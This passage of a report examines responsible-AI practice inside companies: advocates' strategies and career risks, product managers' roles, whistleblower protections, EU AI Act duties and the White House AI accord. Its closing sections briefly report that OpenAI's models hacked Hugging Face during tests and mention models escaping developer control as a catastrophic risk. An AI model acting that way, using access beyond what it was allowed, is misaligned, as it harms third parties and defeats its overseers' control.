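The researchers then presented their early findings at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company could improve. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. That is much more power than most ethics staff have, since their role is advisory.

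Later studies suggest that some of the 2019 obstacles have eased more than others:

| Obstacle in 2019 | Later evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers did much of the work | Deng and colleagues find more dedicated jobs, though too few staff | Substantial |
| Companies waited for bad press or legal trouble | More companies have compulsory checks and internal audits, but all 16 of Wang and colleagues' interviewees still named bad press as a major motivator | Partial |
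| Metrics missed the value of the work | Some staff now have documentation targets, while Ali and colleagues still found that growth and revenue metrics came first | Partial |
| Nobody knew who was accountable | More companies have oversight boards, but the executives in Pearl Meyer's survey still disagreed | Partial |
| Personal rewards conflicted with company values | Practitioners still say that promotion depends on shipping products | Little |

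Companies seem to have found it easier to add jobs and procedures than to change what they reward, probably because a new post affects one budget while new promotion criteria affect every product team. The comparison is rough because the later studies mostly cover different people and companies. Rakova and colleagues interviewed only people who already did some responsible AI work, and found some of them through other interviewees, so conditions elsewhere in 2019 may have been worse.

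### What product managers decide when direction is vague

Engineers and ethics staff often describe product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product ships and whether anyone has time to fix it first. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers how they see their own role. They interviewed 25 in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada.

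Google funded the research. An unnamed Californian technology company sent the interview invitation to its employees and partners, with an assurance that it would not see the data. People could take part if they used generative AI in their everyday work, even if they didn't build it into products. Only about half the survey respondents were product managers by title, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Some of the "responsible practices" they reported may therefore just be careful use of a chatbot.

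The interviewees generally saw themselves as "guardrails", people who uphold standards set by someone more senior. Many thought another team was dealing with responsible AI, and one said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." So engineers may be waiting for a product manager to decide while the product manager waits for an executive. Another interviewee explained why few people volunteer to slow things down: "I want to get promoted, but I can't because I can't ship this thing."

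When leaders give vague direction, product managers mostly do what needs no budget or permission. They check a model's answers for obvious mistakes, keep private data out of it, or ask a supplier how it was trained. In the survey, 46.9% said they had considered data privacy and acted to protect it. Fewer had tested for fairness or bias (30.0%), audited a generative AI tool (25.4%) or done adversarial testing (14.2%), and 19.8% had done nothing on the list. The manager of the hiring filter could tell colleagues not to paste applications into a public chatbot, but would need senior leaders' support to hire two specialists and postpone the launch.

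When the survey asked about obstacles, nearly 77% of respondents said it was unclear what "responsibility" looks like, and 27% said they faced none of the listed obstacles. These add up to almost 104%, so at least one figure must be wrong unless some people chose both answers. The 77% is therefore not safe to quote, though the interviews also suggest that many managers are unsure what to do.

Smith and colleagues then examined how people's workplaces related to the practices they followed, allowing for industry and company size. Leadership commitment, written principles and a generative AI policy were each linked to all eight practices in the survey. Clear incentives were linked to six of them, including audits and bias testing, but not to protecting privacy or documenting data and models.

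People whose company had a generative AI policy were much more likely to do adversarial testing. The paper says "fourteen times more likely", but its figure of 14.44 is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, their odds would be 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 14.44 gives a rate of about 43%, which is less than nine times as high. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of rates is wider for common practices. With an odds ratio of 7.06, the paper's figure for company principles and ethics training, a rate of 20% would become about 64%, or just over three times as high.

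Even with the arithmetic corrected, the survey can't establish that leaders caused the difference, because each person described both their workplace and their own behaviour, at a single point in time. Someone who cares about responsible AI may both test more and be more likely to know about the company's policy. Smith and colleagues also suggest that companies may introduce policies and adversarial testing together, in which case the policy might do little by itself. The interviews make it plausible that leadership matters, because managers explain what they can't do without it, but the size of the effect is unknown.

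### The business case and its critics

Staff who want money or time from leaders often argue that responsible AI pays, for example by earning trust. The employee of the small hiring company told Wang and colleagues that without the trust of underserved communities and small businesses, "we will not make profits".

Concern for reputation can also persuade leaders. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, a European insurer modelled the harm it would suffer, including lost clients and brand damage, if the media exposed bias in one of its algorithms. "Once we showed the downstream risks, the conversation changed," an executive said. Practitioners also argue that a problem costs less to fix before launch than afterwards. Some companies that can't afford to compete on the largest models hope to stand out by being responsible instead, though one of Wang and colleagues' interviewees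 pointed out that it is easy to claim to be responsible because nobody agrees on how much is enough.

These arguments are reasonable, but they can justify doing nothing. Suppose repairing the hiring filter costs $150,000, and the company would lose $5 million if its bias became public. At a 2% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $100,000, so the company saves money by leaving the filter alone. At 5%, the expected loss is $250,000, and the repair pays for itself. The filter rejects the same qualified women in both cases. They aren't the company's customers, and most will never learn why they were rejected, so their loss enters the calculation only if it might cost the company money.

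The chance of exposure is also very hard to estimate, and the side asking for a change usually has to prove its case. The intern with three bosses worked at a company that made its money from user engagement. To persuade the company to slow the spread of some content, his team had to show that the harm would cost more than the lost engagement. He never saw evidence strong enough to show that.

In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton (2026), 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. The firm attributes much of the difference to accountability. But the two groups were at different stages of using AI, so fully integrated AI may have raised revenue by itself, or growing companies may have had more to spend on both AI and governance.

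Critics object that responsible AI work justified by profit will stop when it no longer seems profitable. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. Wang and colleagues found that responsible AI tends to grow and shrink with the economy. A recession doesn't make a biased filter much less likely to cause a scandal, so leaders who believed the work saved money would have good reason to keep it. Cutting it suggests that they saw it as an extra, or that they needed the cash before the savings would arrive.

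Leaders can more easily hold back a product over safety concerns when they also have business reasons to do so. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved a sexually explicit chatbot indefinitely. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that employees and investors had worried about emotional dependence and about minors seeing explicit material. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also dropping projects its executives considered peripheral. Outsiders can't tell whether the safety concerns would have been enough to stop the chatbot if it had been central to the company's plans. The pause in training during work on Astra is better evidence that OpenAI's leaders will accept setbacks for safety, because that model was central.

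Defenders of the business case reply that it gets resources that moral arguments alone often don't. Two of Wang and colleagues' interviewees thought that even a commitment made for show can create room for real work. The researchers admit that such strategies may be "more of a patch than a treatment". Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells in this field, so they had some interest in finding arguments that persuade businesses to spend.

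The reply is convincing if staff use the money to get something that will outlast the argument. A manager can quietly let a training budget lapse in a bad year, but if fairness testing is part of the release rules, someone has to decide to remove it and may have to explain why. The business case also gets stronger when a law adds a fine for doing nothing.

### What executives report and what their staff report

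Executives often report plenty of oversight in surveys. EY, which sells advice on AI governance, reports that even outside the leading sectors, 61% of companies have a committee overseeing their responsible AI principles. Fewer than 2% have no plans to introduce such measures. Yet 78% of executives in Grant Thornton's 2026 survey lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Both findings could be true, since a company can have a committee without being able to prove what the committee does. Consultancies also have a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses they can help fix.

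Top executives also differ in how they rate their companies' controls. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) surveyed 975 of them at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Chief executives were the least confident. Only 18% of them said their company had strong controls for fairness and bias, compared with an average of 33% across all the executives, so confidence does not simply rise with seniority.

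The gap between executives and other employees can be much larger. In a Harvard Business Review survey, 80% of executives said employees' views shape decisions about AI, but only 27% of non-managers agreed, according to Business Report's *How leaders can gauge their team’s attitude for AI*. The survey covered AI adoption at work in general and didn't measure support for responsible AI, but it is a good reason not to let executives answer for their staff.

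People in different jobs also see different parts of the work. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people, mostly in AI development roles, across 43 countries. Managers tended to describe setting guidelines, arranging training and leading risk assessments, while developers described checking a model's output and finding more representative data. A manager's report that the company has a fairness policy and an engineer's report of having no time to follow it could both be true. In interviews, advocates often complain of leaders who endorse their work but don't give them the resources to do it.

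Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team and said he had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch. He called the company "well-managed" and said "issues like that rarely surface", yet academics had publicly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias several times. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams there. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company.

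## How employees advocate for responsible AI, and what it costs them

Leaders who have never noticed an ethical problem won't seek out the fairness team, so someone has to bring the problem to them. That person is often an advocate, someone who presses for responsible AI inside a company, with or without a formal role. Companies appoint some advocates as champions, but many others take on the work because they expect that nobody else will.

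### Twenty-two advocates and 14 strategies

For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 self-described advocates of responsible AI. Only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight advocated for it when the subject came up in their ordinary work. Ten worked in product management, and most of the rest were designers, researchers, engineers or data scientists. All were based in the United States or Canada.

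Sixteen of the 22 advocates worked at one large technology company. The researchers don't name it, but two of the three work there and list Microsoft as their affiliation. Working there probably got them franker interviews, because people hesitate to complain to outsiders about unreasonable colleagues or indifferent leaders. The six advocates from other organisations told very similar stories, but the researchers found them through personal referrals, so they are weak evidence that the pattern holds across the industry.

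The researchers identified five challenges and 14 strategies for dealing with them. The first two challenges are about persuading people that the work matters, and the other three are about carrying it out.

| Challenge | Strategies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about responsible AI | Speak up at the right moment; use alarming examples; build an audience and adapt to it | Walking a team through an embarrassing failure that the company has already had |
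| They don't see how it applies to their product | Show its business value; point to existing policies; build on values they already hold | Telling a team that its decision to keep AI away from confidential emails already reduces a risk |
| They see advocates as opponents | Sound like a partner; show that goals align; avoid the term "responsible AI"; talk through future scenarios | Telling a new team, "I'm not here to block you" |
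| Nobody is sure what the risks are in this product | Gather views from different specialists; put the concern in a short, concrete form | Writing one page for one team instead of sending a link to company-wide advice |
| Nobody is sure how to deal with them | Accept partial progress; draw on a network of colleagues | Working out the risks of new generative AI features together |

These accounts come from the advocates themselves. Duran and colleagues did not measure whether any of the strategies changes a product, and did not interview the coworkers the advocates were trying to persuade.

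One advocate got executives' attention with a table of 50 rows, one for each gap in the company's practices. The table rated each gap on a "crawl, walk, run" scale that the executives already knew from other projects. Every row was red and rated "crawl". When the executives asked to get to "walk", the advocate told them how long it would take and how many people it would need. The table turned a general worry into a specific request, though the study doesn't report whether the executives granted it. A table like this can also make very different gaps look equally serious, since an out-of-date document and a filter that rejects qualified women each get one red row.

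Other advocates used their own lives as examples. One, who grew up in East Africa, could point out cultural gaps that colleagues had missed, and started a team to collect more globally representative data. The same person once worked with several managers to carefully prepare a business argument based on what customers wanted. The executive who saw the presentation still heard it as an accusation that the company's technology was racist.

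Numbers can help a concern reach more senior people, and some advocates liked being able to report progress instead of describing disasters that hadn't happened. But demanding numbers can also become a way of refusing. One advocate's manager wanted research proposals on sustainability to state how much carbon the research would remove, which the advocate called "an impossible ask".

When advocates can't get a full repair, many settle for what one called "the next best thing". For example, if the engineer testing the hiring filter can't get three weeks to retrain it, an advocate might ask the team to have a recruiter review applications that scored just below the pass mark until the repair is ready. Some qualified women would get a second look, but the team might then treat the temporary measure as the repair.

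### Whether to use the policy or persuade

Advocates at companies with formal policies can tell a team that the work is required, which saves a lot of arguing. One advocate described a review committee that sets a minimum standard teams must meet "or you cannot ship". Even so, many preferred to try something else before citing policy.

One advocate compared the responsible AI policy to a hammer, which can be used to hit everything in sight or to tap a steadied nail until it sticks, in the hope that someone else takes over. The gentler approach is practical because an advocate will need the same team's help again, and a team that feels forced may do only what the form requires. At the organisation studied in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, one team filled in its assessment templates after finishing the work, purely to show clients that it had complied.

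This preference for persuasion is somewhat at odds with what ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues, that a legal requirement was their most effective argument. One explanation is that persuasion may work better when everyone knows the advocate could turn to enforcement. An advocate with no policy to fall back on might use the same friendly words and get nothing. Duran and colleagues' interviews can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of having a policy behind it.

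The advocates also said that they were still needed even with formal policy. People who call themselves advocates were likely to say this, but the argument doesn't depend on their testimony. A policy can state what a system must achieve, but not how to achieve it in every product, and many cases involve trade-offs that require expertise. At the startup, for example, the developers finished their log without fully meeting Article 12. Duran and colleagues conclude that advocacy will remain necessary until ordinary product teams can find, measure and reduce these risks themselves.

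### When softer words soften the demand

Several advocates avoid the term "responsible AI". One talks to product teams about good user experience instead. Another asks colleagues to imagine the product a year from now, after three things have gone wrong, and to discuss how they could have made those things less likely. That advocate had seen people put more energy into campaigning against an exercise because of its name than the exercise itself would have required.

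An interviewee in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, whom the researchers call Kate, said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. Instead, she told them she was there to help them make a better product.

This can get a team to listen to an advocate, but it can also change what the team agrees to do. The hiring filter in the earlier example passes 36 of 40 qualified men and 36 of 60 qualified women, or 72% of all qualified applicants. Suppose an advocate avoids mentioning fairness and says that the filter misses too many good candidates. The engineers adjust it, and it now passes all 40 qualified men and the same 36 women. The overall pass rate rises to 76%, so the team can truthfully report that the product is better, but the gap between the pass rates for men and women has grown from 30 percentage points to 40.

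The advocate could have prevented this by keeping the test but describing it without ethical language, for example by asking that the filter pass at least 85% of qualified applicants in every group. The team couldn't meet that requirement by helping only men.

Soft wording also causes problems later. If every email describes a user experience problem, nobody reading the emails after a scandal will be able to tell that an employee warned of discrimination. The employee may also find it harder to claim legal protection as a whistleblower, since that usually depends on having reported a breach of the law or a serious danger.

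Duran and colleagues cite research on the "moral mum effect", employees' reluctance to call a problem at work an ethical one, particularly when they have little status. Other research they cite suggests that ethical talk spreads when people hear it regularly, especially from leaders. If so, an advocate who wins an argument by avoiding the word "fairness" may also make it harder for colleagues to use the word later. Neither study of advocates tested this, so it is a reason to be cautious about tact but not to give it up.

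### Stories for people who think it doesn't apply to them

Adjusting the message only helps an advocate if people are listening. At the organisation studied in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, most data scientists did the minimum even though the governance team coached them, explained its goals and followed up on their progress. One skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own task. Another immediately told the researchers that the project raised no concerns when they asked directly.

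The researchers suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Practitioners had heard so much about bias by race and gender that they thought responsible AI meant nothing else. If a project didn't involve either, they stopped looking for problems and so overlooked privacy, safety and other people the system might treat badly.

The researchers designed their "sticky stories" to be concrete, severe, surprising, relevant to the reader's own system, and varied enough to cover different people and harms. In one, a company's maintenance software repeatedly postpones repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The one disabled employee who depends on the lift is eventually trapped for hours. A reader who builds maintenance software might not have foreseen this, because no engineer in the story made a decision about disability.

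Software writes the stories in several steps, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. The practitioner describes the system, its purpose and a typical use.
2. The model lists people the system could affect, including some that its makers would probably forget. For a film recommendation system, these might be film producers whose income depends on what it recommends.
3. It combines these people with a fixed list of harms, such as unequal access to opportunities, and writes a story for each combination.
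4. It rewrites the stories to be less predictable, using its first attempts as examples of what to avoid.
5. The software groups similar stories together and picks from the smallest groups, which are likely to contain the most unusual ones.
6. The model adds detail, a second model checks the result, and the system selects the two most severe stories.

The researchers first compared 120 of these stories with 120 plain ones of similar length, which the same model had written from a single simple prompt. GPT-4o rated 78% of the sticky stories as surprising, against 35% of the plain ones, and 99% as severe, against 68%. But it rated fewer of them as relevant (89%, against 98%), because some were too dramatic to relate to easily. Using a model to judge its own writing is not ideal, but a human rater who checked 30 stories mostly agreed with it, except on severity, where the model had rated the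 plain stories too highly.

The more important test involved 29 practitioners working on their own projects. To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, the researchers advertised it as a study of evaluating machine learning in general and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. Each participant first looked for possible harms without any stories, then did a similar task with either plain or sticky stories, assigned at random.

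| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Participants given plain stories tended to skim them, and one asked if they could just copy and paste a scenario as their answer. Those given sticky stories more often stopped to connect them with something they knew. One participant, who worked on code generation, began by saying of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it". They spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. After reading the stories, they thought them implausible but accepted that a coding tool could work worse for projects not written in English.

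The comparison between the two groups is reasonably fair because both read their stories in the second task, and the difference in time is large. The comparison with having no stories is weaker, because everyone did that task first and could have improved with practice. The extra time could also reflect confusion, and people in the sticky group listed only about one more harm each than in the first task.

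Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. All six from the sticky group described changes, such as checking data labels more strictly or recruiting a wider range of people for data collection. The three from the plain group mostly described intentions. People who had done something were probably more willing to answer, and nobody checked what they reported.

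The kind of story made little difference to the five participants who were already keen on responsible AI. A company that tests its new tools on enthusiasts may therefore learn very little about how everyone else will react. Whether or not the stories are relevant to a participant's own project, the method is also biased, because it selects them for severity and surprise regardless of how likely they are, so a team with one spare week could easily spend it on a memorable harm that will never happen.

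### Unpaid work, refusals and career risk

Most advocates do this work on top of another job. One described it as a series of taxes: the voluntary hours, the preparation, the arguing, and then asking for resources and "getting shut down over and over again". Much of what the advocates described was negotiation, but none of the 22 had formal training in it. Many took refusals personally because they had taken up the subject out of personal concern.

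Praise from leaders could make advocacy harder. One advocate's leaders said they loved responsible AI but left it out of the company's objectives, and people got little recognition for working on it. Another advocate felt most deflated when the company could clearly have afforded to spend more and chose not to.

Some advocates questioned how long they could continue. One, drained by working with people who didn't care, now concentrates mainly on those who do. This is sensible self-protection, but it means that the least interested teams get the least help, even though their products may be no safer than other teams' products.

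Two years earlier, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described how the risk falls on individuals. Ali and colleagues call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to build support for new practices without the authority to require them. Their companies had published principles but often gave nobody the power to enforce them or a routine way to object. Whether a team fixed a problem could depend on who was present. One ethics worker would find out in advance which person on a team had the most influence.

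Under these conditions, an objection to a launch looks like one person choosing to cause trouble. If that person stays silent and the product causes harm, they may have been the only one who knew. Dave started his company's AI ethics work and eventually left because he could see himself having to become a whistleblower. "I realized there were really no protections in place for me," he said. He also thought companies failed to recognise the pressure of telling a team to cancel a launch, a task that often fell to people too junior to make that decision.

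Several interviewees said the burden of advocacy was heavier for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a woman of colour who had worked at several technology companies, said the people most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves. She felt she had to speak up when something seemed badly wrong, and then stay graceful when colleagues attacked her for it. The advocate whose customer research an executive took as an accusation of racism faced a similar problem. Personal stories may be among the more persuasive things an advocate can offer, but telling them can do the most harm to the people whose stories are most relevant.

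The difficulty of recruiting for the study is also evidence of caution. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. Neither this study nor the later one counts how many advocates missed a promotion or lost a job, so the evidence that advocates feel at risk is much better than the evidence on how often they suffer these consequences.

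A minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required impact assessments and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Most of them liked this arrangement. It probably reduces the personal risk of raising a problem, because an employee who does so during a required review is doing a job the company asked for.

### When persuasion fails

The next step is usually to go over someone's head. This is less of a personal challenge when there is an escalation path, an agreed route for taking an unresolved concern to someone with authority to decide it. Without one, advocates in Duran and colleagues' study tried to win over each level of management in turn.

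One advocate explained that even sympathetic managers will struggle to pass a concern on unless they have "a tangible thing", such as a single page or a few slides. For the hiring filter, an employee might write that it rejects 24 of 60 qualified women, that a repair would take three weeks and two hiring specialists, and that someone must choose between delay and release by Friday. The number 24 is hard to soften as managers pass it up. If the executive in charge decides to launch anyway, there is at least a record of who decided and what they knew.

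Employees who escalate a concern still need a senior leader who will act on it. A former engineer and ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it meant getting in the way of a launch.

Employees can also act together. They might simply form a network to compare notes on what works, or they might protest publicly. One advocate in Duran and colleagues' paper thought the job impossible without some kind of collective action. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. Employees protested again in December 2020, when the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper, but she did not return.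 Gebru said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

Acting as a group gives employees some protection, since a company can't easily dismiss thousands of people, but it helps less when only a few know about a confidential risk at a frontier developer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They objected that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws covered illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared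 were not yet illegal.

A more recent case shows how hard retaliation is to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger laws, point out that coworkers who see such a case may keep quiet whatever the truth is.

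### Whistleblower rules in California and the EU

California's legislature has since given some employees of frontier AI developers specific protection through *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the bill works alongside the state's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in every industry. The EU instead applies its general 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act.

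| | SB 53 | California's general law | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety and transparency rules | A breach of the law | A breach of the AI Act |
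| Where they can report it | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate | A government agency, a manager or a colleague who can investigate | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

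The second ground for reporting may prove more useful. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who reasonably believes the company is ignoring its framework can report that as a breach, without having to predict 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues leave this out when they criticise the law's threshold. Their example is an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's tests would lead to the hack of Hugging Face in July. The danger might not have looked catastrophic enough in advance to meet the threshold, but if the employee had good reason to think the tests broke OpenAI's published rules, California law would probably have protected a report to the attorney general.

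Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report.

An employee who loses her job after reporting a danger has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps in the OpenAI case, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal and the company holds most of the records.

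SB 53's special protection excludes many people who might notice a danger. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and a California Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. An engineer who discovers a risk by accident may not qualify either if managing such risks isn't part of her job, though the general law still protects her if she reports a breach. The general law, not SB 53, would also protect the engineer with the hiring filter if she had reasonable cause to believe that the filter discriminates illegally. SB 53 doesn't cover warnings to the press, so a public letter like the one in 2024 would still be risky.

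Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU whistleblower directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and they can go to a public authority without telling their employer first. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason.

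EU law also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so employees in Paris and Berlin may have to follow different procedures. The European Commission's AI Office has run an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025.

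Both systems still leave a gap for someone who sees a serious danger that is neither illegal nor catastrophic. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The bill was still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in support of it. The California attorney general's first annual summary of reports from people using the state's new protection is not due until 2027.

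## Laws, customers and outside auditors

An employee can use a law by telling colleagues what the company would lose by ignoring it, even without reporting a breach. Customers can give advocates a similar argument by refusing to buy a product until its maker answers questions about it.

### How outside pressure reaches an engineer

A small chance of bad publicity may not persuade a company to spend $150,000 repairing the hiring filter that rejects 24 of 60 qualified women.

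Suppose an employer that pays $400,000 a year for the filter will renew its contract only if the maker reports how often qualified men and qualified women pass. The maker's sales manager wants good results before the renewal date. Its lawyers want to check the figures, because a false statement in a contract could bring a lawsuit. Neither can produce the figures, so they go to the engineer who found the problem. She can now ask for two hiring specialists and three weeks, and the sales department will support her request.

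A law works in much the same way, though the lawyers usually notice it first. Responsible AI staff gain a budget because the company needs work they know how to do. They gain authority because few executives want to be responsible for overruling a legal requirement. They can lose both if the lawyers decide that the law doesn't apply.

Deng and colleagues describe compliance with existing and expected regulation as a powerful way to get companies to invest, citing 11 of their 161 studies. Practitioners in these studies present responsible AI as a condition of selling in a regulated market, which is harder to dismiss than an appeal to ethics. The argument works best in companies with established legal and compliance departments, because managers already listen to and fund those departments.

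Rules that haven't taken effect can help too. Staff cited the EU AI Act before it took effect, and the startup that turned the Act into engineering tasks did so even though none of its products counted as high risk.

Privacy came first in all four surveys in the review that compared how practitioners rank different concerns. Deng and colleagues connect this with the strength of existing privacy law. The surveys don't show whether practitioners would have cared about privacy without those laws, but the rankings of fairness and transparency varied between surveys, so the agreement on privacy needs some explanation.

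The evidence on customers is thinner. The review cites two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once staff could show that customers wanted it. Customer demand is a more immediate argument than the claim that responsible AI earns trust in the long run, because a particular sale depends on meeting it. But customers ask only for what they need. An employer may want to know why the filter ranked one applicant above another, but the rejected applicants have no contract through which to ask for anything.

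Outside pressure also directs effort towards whatever the rule or contract measures. The bias audits that New York City requires compare pass rates among *all* applicants in each group. The hiring filter passes 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so it would get a perfect result. The company could truthfully publish that result and still reject the 24 qualified women. The employer's contract would help more here, because it focuses on qualified applicants.

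### What the EU AI Act requires now

The EU AI Act already imposes organisational duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, but makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring filters, have more time. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone that date, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

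| Who must comply | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | All of the above, and also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack | The same dates |
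| Makers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring filters | Manage risks, keep logs, design for human oversight and run a quality management system | 2 December 2027 |
| Makers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Largely the same as for stand-alone systems | 2 August 2028 |

A model has systemic risk if it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

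Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must assign responsibility for systemic risks at every level, including oversight by senior management or the board, and give the people who hold it enough staff, money, computing power and information. They must also promote a "healthy risk culture", in which staff can challenge decisions and incentives don't encourage excessive risk. The chapter generally requires outside evaluators as well, except in cases such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

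The engineer with ten days left was missing much of this. If her company trained large general-purpose models and had signed the Code, she could point to its written commitment to name someone responsible and give that person a budget.

Developers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the code of practice. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

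Makers of hiring filters will need a quality management system that sets out in writing what managers and other staff are responsible for. This duty now begins in December 2027 instead of August 2026, so an advocate at such a company has a weaker argument until then. Anyone who won a budget by citing the earlier deadline may have to defend it for another 16 months without a legal duty to point to.

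### The White House accord and its first deadlines

The US government has so far relied on promises from frontier developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

The companies that signed the accord agreed to set up internal controls and teams to deal with the risks they find, bring in independent external auditors, and have a board committee examine the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though it leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will turn these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump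 called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on model safety | 31 December 2026 |
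| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The controls should ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a reasonable priority after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July.

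The commitments are easier to meet than they first appear. A company can meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything, and Stan notes that the audits have no required end date. The minimum standards are internal, so one company's could be much lower than another's. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting date.

An internal safety team also needs executives who will act on its warnings. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. A new team with no power to delay a test could also be ignored.

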